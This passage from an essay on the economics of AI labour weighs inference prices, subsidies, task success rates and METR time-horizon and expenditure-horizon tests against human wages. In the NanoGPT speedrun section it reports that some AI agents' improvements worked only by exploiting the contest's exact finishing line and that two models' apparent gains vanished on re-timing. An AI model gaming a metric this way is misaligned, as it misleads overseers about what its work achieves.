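If the price of a token falls tenfold in a year but each task needs three times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only by a factor of 10/3, and the wait at R = 5 rises from 0.7 to 1.3 years. If the number of tokens grows faster than their price falls, the ratio rises, g is below 1, and the formula gives a negative number. With costs tripling every year, for example, it gives minus 1.5 years at R = 5, which means that AI's cost matched the wage a year and a half ago and has been rising further above it since.

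### Newer models and longer answers

The cost of running the best available model does rise like this. Gundlach and colleagues found that it grew 3- to 18-fold a year on their benchmarks, while the cost of achieving a fixed score fell. Both can happen at once because better results can require many more tokens. If tokens get ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times more. An early version of o3 cost about $3,000 a task on one set of puzzles.

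The philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection. He estimates that the number of tokens a model generates for each task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years, and he argues that recent progress depends on letting models think for longer, which customers pay for with each use. If he's right, progress won't make AI cheap, because each gain in ability also makes it more expensive to use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the burden is real but temporary. Suppose a complicated piece of work costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. If costs then fall tenfold a year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Token use can fall too. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by about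 two-thirds in eight months.

I think Epoch AI wins this exchange, at least where jobs are concerned.

An employer who wants to replace a clerk needs only the cheapest model that can do the clerk's work, not one that can do research mathematics. Ord's figures also look less alarming when compared with the length of the tasks. Over those seven years, the tasks that models could do grew from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take a few hours, so most of the extra tokens went into longer jobs, which would also cost more to give to a person.

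The objection still holds for work at the edge of what AI can do. A law firm whose rivals use the best model may feel that it has to use it too and pay the rising price. Epoch AI also concedes that the fast price declines it found may partly come from measuring with benchmarks, where small distilled models do unusually well. These models tend to be more brittle on other tasks, and models below a certain size probably can't manage a long and varied job. If so, the price of answering benchmark questions will keep falling after the price of using AI for office work has leveled off.

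### Whether AI companies sell below cost

Falling prices are weak evidence that AI is getting cheaper to provide if someone is subsidizing them. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that AI companies with spare capacity have sold inference below its marginal cost to win customers, and that prices may rise when they stop. Keith Lee, a finance professor whom Rogelberg interviewed, similarly says that flat monthly subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving the heaviest users. The claim about spare capacity fits 2024 better than late 2026, when companies were bidding up the rent on old chips. But it is reasonable to suspect a subsidy, since the biggest AI companies lose money.

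An AI company can make a profit on every token it sells and still lose billions of dollars because it's training the next model, so its losses don't prove that AI costs too much to replace most workers.

It looks very unlikely that Anthropic was selling below cost in the third quarter of 2026. According to Fortune's November report on its securities filing, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were just under $17.6 billion. For the cost of serving customers to exceed revenue, everything else, including training, research and sales, would have to cost less than $567 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, but doesn't divide it between serving and training. Even if all of it went on serving, revenue would exceed it by about $7 billion. Some customers on flat subscriptions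 may cost more than they pay, but the average customer doesn't seem to.

OpenAI's results are less reassuring. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. If more than about 48% of that went to serving users, OpenAI spends more on serving than it earns. That's possible, but the totals don't separate serving from training. OpenAI also serves an enormous number of free ChatGPT users, and their cost is weak evidence of whether a business that pays by the token is getting a subsidy.

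Open-weight models offer a check that doesn't depend on either company's accounts. Many of the firms that sell access to these models didn't train them and have no research costs to recover, so they mostly need to cover chips and power. They could sell at a loss for a while, but it's hard to see why so many would do so for years. On the science exam, the price of open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, almost as fast as the 5.3 for all models.

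Even if the suspicion is right, OpenAI could cover all its costs, including training, by charging about 2.1 times as much, provided it kept all its customers. By the same formula, that increase would add ln(2.1)/ln(g) years to the wait, or about four months if the price of the same work falls tenfold a year and about a year and a half at Zhu's much slower rate.

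## The case that cost decides task by task

Neil Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the economics of computing. Like Hanke, he thinks companies won't give work to AI unless it saves them money, even if AI can do the work. But he thinks the cost of AI compared with a person varies too much between tasks, and between companies that need the same task done, for a single answer to cover most jobs. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), Thompson and his colleague Damian Saccocio expect AI to become cheaper than people "task by task and firm by firm".

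### The computer vision study

The group's best-known evidence is about *computer vision*, software that recognizes things in images. Earlier researchers had mostly measured "exposure", the share of tasks that AI might be able to do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how many of those tasks a company would save money by automating. They chose vision because researchers already knew roughly what such systems cost to build. Their wage data came from 2022 and their computing prices from 2023, so the results describe a past market.

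The researchers started with O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that divides occupations into tasks, and picked out by hand the ones a vision system could do, such as checking that trays contain the right items. Thompson's article puts the total at about 1,000 tasks in roughly 800 occupations, but the study lists 420 tasks, 414 of which occur in the non-farm businesses it covers.

For each task, they asked an average of nine people who knew the work how often a worker could get it wrong and still count as qualified. They used the answers to set the accuracy the AI had to reach. Higher accuracy takes more example images, so they estimated how many the system would need and what it would cost to collect them. They then added $1,765,000 for engineers to build the system over six months, $242,840 a year for maintenance, and the cost of the computing needed to train, retrain and run it. They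 assumed a system would last five years and compared its total cost over that time with the wages and benefits it would save.

Running the system cost very little. The researchers assumed that it would need a rented chip, at about 40 cents an hour, for as many hours as people had spent on the task. They deliberately overestimated the hours, since such a chip could classify nearly 14,000 images a second.

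Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in the businesses studied. Automation would have saved money on 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. The result was fairly stable when Svanberg and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time. Even with engineering costs cut by 80%, for example, automation would have saved money on no more than 33% of the pay for vision tasks.

The engineering cost is the weakest part of the model. Svanberg and colleagues used the same figure for every task, taken from a single demand-forecasting project that did not involve images. They also tried a "bare-bones" version, in which data and computing were free and a small team built the system for $165,000 and maintained it for $122,840 a year. That raised the share of work worth automating, measured by pay, to 49%, so people remained cheaper for about half of it even on very generous assumptions.

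### Fixed cost in a small bakery

The study's example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so the bakery pays each baker $2,880 a year to do it, or $14,400 for all five. A camera and a vision system could do the checking instead.

Building the system and maintaining it for five years would cost $2,979,200, or $595,840 a year. Running it would add about $48 a year for each baker (6% of 2,000 working hours, at 40 cents an hour). Leaving out interest and the cost of collecting images, the comparison looks like this:

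| Number of bakers | AI's yearly cost per baker | Yearly pay saved per baker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $119,216 | $2,880 |
| 50 | $11,965 | $2,880 |
| 211 | $2,872 | $2,880 |
| 1,000 | $644 | $2,880 |

The AI would cost the small bakery about forty times as much as its bakers' time, but it would cost a company with 1,000 bakers less than a quarter as much as their time. Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even point the *minimum viable scale*. Here it is about 210 bakers, or about 55 with the bare-bones system.

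Few companies have that many people doing the same thing. The typical American employee works for a company with 500 to 749 employees, but those employees work in many occupations, each made up of many tasks. Almost no vision task was worth automating in a company of that size. For a company with 5,000 employees, automation could have saved money on less than a tenth of the vision work, and even a company as big as Walmart would have left 15% of it to people.

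Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if companies shared a single system that did a given task for the whole American economy, automation would save money on 88% of the pay for vision tasks. This calculation uses the same technology and wages as the 23% estimate and differs only in how many users divide the fixed cost.

Sharing a system among companies is hard, partly because one that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding tumors in ultrasound images. Companies may also not want to hand over their images, and a seller has to persuade thousands of them to buy. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, adds that the 88% depends on sellers keeping their prices competitive. A seller with no rivals could charge almost as much as its customers would save in wages, leaving them little reason to switch from workers to AI.

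### What the 23% measures

Some of the confusion about this number comes from MIT. *Rethinking AI's impact*, a press release from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), gives the figure correctly but then rewords it as "about one-fourth of the jobs where vision is a key component". *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), goes further and says AI will displace a quarter of "potential tasks–and jobs" in the near term.

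The 23% is a share of the pay for vision tasks, and those tasks are a small part of most jobs that include them. About 36% of jobs had at least one vision task, and 8% had at least one that was worth automating. In most of that 8%, automation would have replaced only a small part of the work, such as checking the flour in a baker's job.

For the same reason, the other 77% isn't evidence that three-quarters of jobs are safe. The study doesn't cover the 98.4% of pay that goes to work other than vision tasks. It also didn't estimate costs for language models, the kind of AI Hanke is mostly talking about.

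### Why language models change the result

A company that wants a custom vision system has to pay engineers to build it before it can use it. A language model already exists, and its developer spreads the cost of training it over millions of customers. Thompson accepts that this makes language models far cheaper to start using. In the vision study's terms, they are closer to one system shared by the whole economy than to a separate system built by each company.

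The furniture shop spent $6,000 on set-up and then saved $1.98 with each AI reply, so it would recover the set-up cost within a year if it received about 3,030 letters. If set-up had cost $1,765,000, as it did for the vision system, the shop would have needed about 890,000 letters that year.

Svanberg and colleagues expected their reasoning to apply to language models as well, though with lower costs. They noted that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones do, and that companies already have plenty of text. But they thought companies would still need *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a bit more on specialized material, such as facts about a company's products. That expectation now looks too pessimistic for simple work. The furniture shop doesn't fine-tune anything, because it sends the model its refund rules with each letter.

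Some fixed cost remains, however. Somebody has to find the right information, connect the model to the company's records and make sure it can access only the data it should. Brookings calls this kind of customization the "last mile". A shop with one tidy database and a hospital with six old ones pay the same price per token, but this work might take a week in the shop and a year in the hospital.

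Hanke's point about resources is more relevant to language models than it was to computer vision. Language models have less fixed cost to recover, so the cost of each use matters more, whereas running a computer vision system cost almost nothing.

### How often AI's work is usable

The group's newer study measures the quality of AI's work, which determines how much checking and correction a company must pay for. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET that involve text and wrote up to two realistic examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job then graded the results from 1 to 9, giving more than 60,000 grades. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without changes, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

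Across all models, 60% of the answers got at least a 7, about 50% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. Thompson estimates that about two-thirds of the best models' answers are usable without changes. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest of these models are now more than a year old. If that rate kept rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, as it did during the study, it would be close to 80% at the end of 2026.

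Success rates differed less between kinds of work than one might expect. They were 50% for legal tasks, 64% for office and administrative tasks, and 69% for the written part of installation and repair work. Success fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the leading models will succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks. They consider this an upper bound, because it assumes progress won't slow down.

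These tasks were easier than real work in some ways. Mertens and colleagues used only tasks on which AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of a person's time. Each model got all the information it needed in the question and answered in 700 words or fewer, so it never had to search through files or ask a colleague what the customer wanted. The study also leaves out the cost of putting AI to work. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens warning that the success rates are not the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

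Some simple algebra shows what a success rate is worth. Suppose a task costs *w* when an employee does it. With AI, the company pays *c* for inference and *k* for an employee to check the result. A share *p* of the results are usable, and the employee does the rest again from the beginning. Ignoring set-up, and assuming that the checker catches every bad result, AI is cheaper if

c + k + (1 − p)w < w, or more simply, c + k < pw

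A reply at the furniture shop costs $3 when an employee writes it. If two-thirds of AI drafts are usable, AI saves money only if inference and checking together cost less than $2 per draft. Inference costs 2 cents, so checking has to take less than about four minutes. That's enough time to check a short letter. But a lawyer may need almost as long to check a legal argument as to write one, because the only way to find a missing precedent is to look for it. If checking takes more than two-thirds as long as doing the work, AI with this success rate doesn't save money even if inference is free.

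Thompson points out that an AI with a success rate of two-thirds may handle certain kinds of letter well every time and fail at the others, or it may fail unpredictably on any letter. Without AI, 300 letters would cost the shop $900. If the shop knows which 200 the AI will get right, it can send those replies unread and have the employee write the other 100, for about $304. If it doesn't know, the employee has to read all 300 drafts at 50 cents each and then rewrite 100 of them, which brings the total to $456. AI saves money in both cases, but the shop still needs far more of its employee's time in the second.

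### Full and partial automation

In both cases the shop divides the work between AI and a person. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a paper from March 2026, argue that this is often the cheapest arrangement, and may stay that way. The 2024 study gave companies only two choices for each task, to automate it or not. Li and colleagues let a company choose how accurate its AI should be:

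total cost = pay for the work left to people + cost of building and running the AI

Greater accuracy saves more work but also costs more. A company should keep paying for accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the work it saves.

Li and colleagues measure the work an AI saves by treating a visual task as ruling out possibilities. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal that could belong to any of 256 equally common species. That takes the equivalent of eight yes-or-no decisions, since halving 256 eight times leaves one. If an AI narrows the list to four species, two decisions remain, so the AI has done three-quarters of the work. Li and colleagues assume that it also saves three-quarters of the zoologist's time.

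The cost of accuracy rises steeply. Researchers trained image models with 80 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of categories, and fitted a curve to the results. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part has a defect, a small system could replace about 80% of the human work. A bigger one could replace 91%, but it needed four times as many images and about a hundred times as much computing to train. A company with a lot of parts to inspect might pay for the extra 11 percentage points, but most would leave the doubtful cases to a person. With 500 possible answers, the same upgrade raised the share from 35% to 75%, so it would be worth buying much more often.

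Li and colleagues find that when each company builds its own systems, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The total rises to 96.7% if all the companies in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares one. Even then, the work that is cost-effective to automate accounts for less than 4% of all American pay.

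The 10.8% is less than half of the 23% from 2024, even though companies in the newer model have an extra option. This is probably partly because Li and colleagues required the AI to match a typical worker's error rate, while the earlier study required it only to match the highest error rate an employer would tolerate. They also counted only the visual part of each task. Two papers from the same group differ this much about mostly the same tasks, so there is little reason to trust either percentage as a precise figure.

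Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, quotes one of the paper's authors, Martin Fleming, calling partial automation "pervasive". That fits the firm-level results, but in the results for the whole economy, when everyone shares one system, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points, because even very expensive accuracy costs little per user. The claim that people will go on sharing these tasks with AI therefore depends on each company building its own system, which most companies that use language models don't do.

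The idea that AI saves human time in proportion to the uncertainty it removes is also doubtful. Li and colleagues support it with experiments on how quickly people react and read. But a zoologist may have to examine an animal as carefully to choose among four species as among 256. Li and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which radiologists didn't always become more accurate when they saw an AI's predictions.

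The argument about the last steps of accuracy probably does apply to language models, though for a somewhat different reason. Thompson thinks that getting from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step, and the furniture shop example shows why companies would want to take it. If usable drafts rise from 90% to 99% but the employee still reads every one, the cost of a reply falls only from 82 cents to 55 cents, leaving out set-up and failures. If the shop trusts the AI enough to stop reading the drafts, the cost falls to 2 cents. Most of the saving comes only when the shop no longer needs a person to check the replies.

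### Where this supports Hanke and where it doesn't

Hanke is right that AI can be good enough to do a task and still cost too much. Measured by pay, this was true of 77% of vision tasks at 2022 wages if each company had to build its own system. Anyone who predicts job losses only from what AI can do is ignoring cost.

But the vision study gives little support to Hanke's explanation for AI's high cost. He blames water, power and physical capital, whereas those systems were expensive because of engineers and data. Svanberg and colleagues tried chip rents from 10 cents to $1 an hour, and the change made little difference to their result. Sharing a system lowers each company's engineering costs but not its running costs.

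The evidence also contradicts the general claim that AI costs more than people. For the same vision tasks, the share worth automating was 23% or 88%, depending on who shared the system. Occupations differ just as much. Li and colleagues estimate that if industries shared their systems, vision AI could take over more than 24% of an airport security screener's working time, nearly all of it through full automation. For a zoologist, they estimate about 6%, all of it through partial automation, because there are so many species to tell apart.

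Thompson's "task by task" view also has a weakness, because it fits almost any future. His group has estimated full costs for vision tasks, which account for a tiny share of all pay, and has measured quality but not cost for thousands of text tasks. Until someone estimates both cost and quality for language models, his approach can show that Hanke's claim is too general, but not how many jobs the claim is right about.

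Differences between tasks also protect fewer jobs as AI gets cheaper. Suppose AI costs between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as a person, depending on the task, with a quarter of tasks in each tenfold band of that range. AI is then cheaper for half of all tasks. If its full cost falls tenfold, it's cheaper for three-quarters, and after another tenfold fall it's at least as cheap for all of them. Svanberg and colleagues similarly found that each equal gain in the share worth automating required costs to fall by the same factor. In their simulations, half the pay for vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if the cost of a whole system halved every year. If it fell by only 10% a year, that wouldn't happen even by 2042.

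For tasks that need a lot of set-up or checking, the slower simulation may be the better guide, because cheaper inference doesn't lower the cost of people's time.

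## What AI costs compared with a person on the same task

Hanke gave no figures for the cost of AI or of people. Both figures exist for some software work, because skilled people and AI agents have attempted the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the main record of those tests and covers more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security.

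### The time horizon

For most of the tasks, the testers pay contractors to do the work as quickly as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it finishes.

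Suppose a model completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. At $120 an hour, an engineer would cost $240 for a two-hour task, so $240 is the figure to compare with the AI's cost.

The horizons are rough estimates. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), they are based on only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the true figure could often be half the estimate or twice it. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

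The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long those tasks take a person, has grown fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But a time horizon doesn't measure cost. A model with a one-week horizon could use $50 of tokens per task or $50,000.

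### Ord's hourly rate for AI

In December 2025, Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He divides the cost of running a model on a task as long as its 50% horizon by the number of hours the task takes a person. By this measure, a model that costs $30 to run on a two-hour task costs $15 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

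He couldn't use the testers' bills, because the testers want to know the best a model can do and let it run until more spending stops helping, sometimes long after that. Instead, he used a chart of how each model's time horizon grows as the testers spend more on each task. The line for people is nearly straight, because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The models' lines climb steeply and then flatten out.

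Ord read a human rate of $120 an hour off the chart, then looked for the point on each model's line where an hour of work was cheapest. He calls this the model's sweet spot. He found that the cost rises a great deal when a model works near the limit of what it can do:

| Model | Where on its line | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
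| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At its limit, o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer does for $180, and it would fail half the time. On the chart, models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. If that pattern held, part of the growth in time horizons would come from spending more on each task, and companies would have to wait after each advance until they could afford to use it. This is the best available evidence for Hanke's comparison.

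Ord calls the evidence moderate, and he particularly doubts the cost figures for the OpenAI models. When the testers drew the chart, they had only estimated prices for o3 and GPT-5, based on an earlier model called o1. He wouldn't be surprised if the real costs were several times lower, and he warns readers not to rely on the finding that these models cost as much as people. Everything else in the table costs $13 an hour or less.

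### What successful runs cost

The testers also publish their raw data, including how many tokens most runs used. A 2026 reanalysis priced those tokens and calculated a *cost ratio* for each task, which is the AI's inference cost divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. It used successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon. The median ratio for the leading models of the time was about 3%, or $3.60 for work that an engineer does in an hour for $120. The ratio did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

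The same data can show what happens if a company limits AI spending on each task to a certain share of the human cost. The length of task that models could complete at least half the time doubled about every three months, both with no limit and with a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost. The tight limit ruled out some models, but enough others fitted within it to maintain that rate.

These results differ from Ord's by a factor of ten or more, though both come from the same series of tests. Most of the difference comes from how he connects a budget with a horizon. Suppose a model can do two-hour tasks for $2 each and some four-hour tasks for $20 each. If the testers raise the spending limit from $2 to $20, the model completes more of the four-hour tasks. The horizon is a point on a curve fitted to all the tasks, so these extra successes raise it, perhaps from an hour and a half to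 two hours. Ord's method then divides the $20 limit by the two-hour horizon and gets $10 an hour, although the model spent only $2 on each two-hour task, or $1 an hour.

GPT-5's runs fit this explanation. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. At budgets above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, the method overstated the median cost by a factor of 9 to 64, and an error that varies so much could easily create or hide a trend.

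Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis, but he doesn't seem to have published a reply. The criticism of his method looks right, and his hourly figures are probably far too high for the tasks he applies them to.

The 3% is too low, though, because it leaves out failures. A company pays for the tokens even when the AI fails, and some models use a lot of them before they stop. Suppose half of all runs fail and a failed run costs five times as much as a successful one. The average run then costs 9% of the human price, and each success costs 18%. The human price may also be too high. The contractors were new to each project, and METR thinks someone who already knew the work would usually be quicker. If an employee takes half as long, the inference for each success still costs 36% as much as the employee, and both adjustments are rather pessimistic.

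A smaller problem is that the data give only the total tokens for each run, so the calculation assumes that half were input and half were output, which have different prices. Models may also do unusually well on tasks that resemble their training data. But these errors would have to be large, and all in the same direction, to bring the ratio near 100%. Counting only the cost of inference, AI was much cheaper than an engineer for the software tasks it could do.

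### Adding failures and checking

The tests also make checking free, because a program scores the results. Most companies have to pay someone to do it.

If an engineer who costs $120 an hour needs an hour and forty minutes for a task, the task costs $200. At a cost ratio of 3%, AI inference for the same task costs $6. If half of the results are usable and the engineer redoes the rest from the beginning, the rework adds an average of $100 per task. With checking at $50 per task, the full cost is $156 and AI saves $44, but with checking at $100, the full cost is $206 and the company would do better without AI.

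The condition is the same as in the furniture shop: inference plus checking must cost less than the success rate times the human cost. Here that comes to $100, which leaves $94 for checking, or 47 minutes of the engineer's time. This table shows how long the engineer can spend on checking before AI stops saving money:

| Inference cost | Half of results usable | 80% of results usable |
|---|---|---|
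| Free | 50 minutes | 80 minutes |
| $6, at a cost ratio of 3% | 47 minutes | 77 minutes |
| $67, at $40 an hour | 17 minutes | 47 minutes |
| $200, at $120 an hour | AI never saves money | AI never saves money |

If Ord's higher figures were right, AI would cost more than a person on many of these tasks, regardless of the cost of checking. But if inference costs around $6, making it free would save only enough to pay for three more minutes of checking. Even if failures raised the average cost of a run to $18, the full cost in the first example would rise only from $156 to $168.

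Mistakes the engineer misses can do more damage. Suppose the engineer misses one bad result in ten, and each one later costs the company $1,000. This happens in one task in twenty and raises the full cost from $156 to $196, which wipes out almost all of the saving. If a mistake costs $10,000, a company would have to check the work much more carefully or leave it to people.

Since inference is so cheap, a company might have the AI try again whenever it fails. METR found, however, that repeated failures on the same task aren't independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of the tasks it fails on the first attempt are ones it never gets right. A second attempt then corrects only one failure in six, and the extra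 checking raises the full cost from $156 to $167. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt would reduce the full cost to $134.

A second attempt does save money if software can check the result. With free checking, one attempt and a human to redo the failures cost $106, while two attempts cost $92. This may partly explain why AI has been so useful in programming, where automated tests are common. Automated tests can't determine whether a consultant's report gives good advice.

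The calculation gets harder for tasks longer than a model's horizon. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, treats an AI's reliability as having a half-life: the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If a task is as long as the 50% horizon, the AI needs two attempts on average for each success. A task twice as long needs four attempts, and one five times as long needs 32. The human cost rises only in proportion to length. If r is the cost ratio of a single attempt, then:

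cost per success ÷ human cost = r × 2^(length of task ÷ time horizon)

At a ratio of 3%, AI inference costs as much as the person when the task is about five times as long as the horizon. If inference gets ten times cheaper, the break-even length rises only to about 8.4 times the horizon, whereas doubling the horizon doubles the length of task that AI can do for less than a person. This is a problem for a forecast that relies on falling prices, because for long tasks a more reliable model is worth more than a cheaper one.

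Stakenborg revised the model after a comment from Ord. A constant half-life looks too pessimistic, because success seems to fall more slowly than that as tasks get longer. A better fit gives about one success in six attempts on tasks five times as long as the horizon. A company could pay for six attempts, but it would also have to find out which one was right. If each check costs 20% of the cost of hiring a person for the task, checking all six costs 120% of it.

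### Larger budgets

All of these tasks have a definite endpoint, such as a program passing its tests. But a lot of expensive work consists of improving something, such as making an engine faster or a drug cheaper, and there is always more to do if someone will pay for it. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work called the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On any larger budget, the person achieves more.

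The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. To estimate what this work cost, the researchers interviewed two of the most successful contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken 142 hours and cut the time by 9.8% in total. The researchers also had an AI estimate the effort behind the other steps, and adjusted its answers upward because it had underestimated those six. Their final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

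Six AI models then worked on the problem by themselves, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, and could use 32 H100 chips to test its ideas. The results depended a lot on the model:

- GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing. Their apparent gains disappeared when the researchers timed the programs again, so their expenditure horizon was zero.
- The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.
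- Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%.

For $10,000, by the same estimate, people would have achieved about 4%.

Experiments accounted for between 70% and 90% of the cost in most runs, far more than running the AI model. This supports Hanke in one respect, because the agents used a lot of chip time, which is scarce. The human contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, and usually worked with one chip at a time. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas. When chips are expensive, a person who thinks for a day before running an experiment can be cheaper than an agent that runs hundreds.

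But METR believes its set-up was wasteful, and cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the result much, because the agents were limited more by their ideas than by the cost of chips. Even with free experiments, an agent that can find improvements worth only 1.5% in total does no more than people could do for $3,750.

METR compares the work to picking apples to explain why agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. An agent quickly picks the apples on the low branches, for less than a person would charge, but then can't reach any more, even if it tries the same tree again. A person is slower but can climb. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its program, mostly small changes to the same few settings. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but occasionally a day's work produced something new.

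The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one", but he would have rejected others because they worked only by exploiting the exact finishing line. He would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 for each 1% gain, the acceptable work was worth about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

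All of these dollar figures depend on the $2,500, which is very uncertain. It excludes time that contributors spent thinking and talking about the problem, which one of them put at around 500 hours over a year. The expenditure horizons change enormously with other estimates of the human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
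| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The general pattern is more convincing than any of these numbers, but it is less relevant to most jobs than it might seem. A company that spends $10,000 on letters is buying thousands of small tasks, and each new letter is another easy one. METR makes the same distinction for time horizons, where a thousand separate one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task. An expenditure horizon of $3,300 might therefore protect an engineer who spends months improving one product, but it doesn't protect a clerk with the same total pay.

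Even the engineer may not be protected for long. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which all came out after the models it tested. Anthropic says that Opus 5 performs similarly to its predecessor with 26% fewer steps, which would lower the cost but not expand what the agent can find. Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules, matters more. It scored 30.2% in July, while Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. If that reflects a better ability to explore, the newer models may find things that the tested models could not. Even stronger models were out by November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

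The study also compared agents working alone with people working alone, while many companies would use both together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight. At $150 an hour, that saves $540 of a researcher's time, which would pay for a lot of tokens. Because everyone in the pilot had an AI, it measures the benefit of a better model but doesn't show how people would have done without one. A company would also still need a researcher for the remaining 4.4 hours.

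### Work outside software

Most people don't write software, so the 3% figure may not apply to them. METR has found that horizons in other fields are growing at similar rates but from very different starting points, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. AI did worse on messier tasks, and it scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work.

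In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of a research organization. None met the organization's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its own index of AI capabilities.

That was only one employer, and an unusual one. Thompson's estimate that about two-thirds of the best models' answers are usable comes from short text tasks that included all the information the model needed. Both results could be right if AI is good at pieces of office work but still poor at combining them.

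A company could try to cut the cost of checking by having AI do it, but it would save nothing if the AI approved its own mistakes. A second model might catch them, but someone would have to show that it does before the company could safely stop paying people to check.

If no result meets the standard, the success rate in the full-cost condition is zero, and AI can't save money. But that condition assumes that a person discards every failed result and starts again, when often the person can repair it. Suppose a report costs $200 when a researcher writes it. An AI drafts it for $6, and the researcher spends $30 of time reading the draft and $80 fixing it. The full cost is $116, so the company saves $84 even if none of the AI's drafts are acceptable as written. The researcher still spends 55% of the time it would take to write the report without AI.

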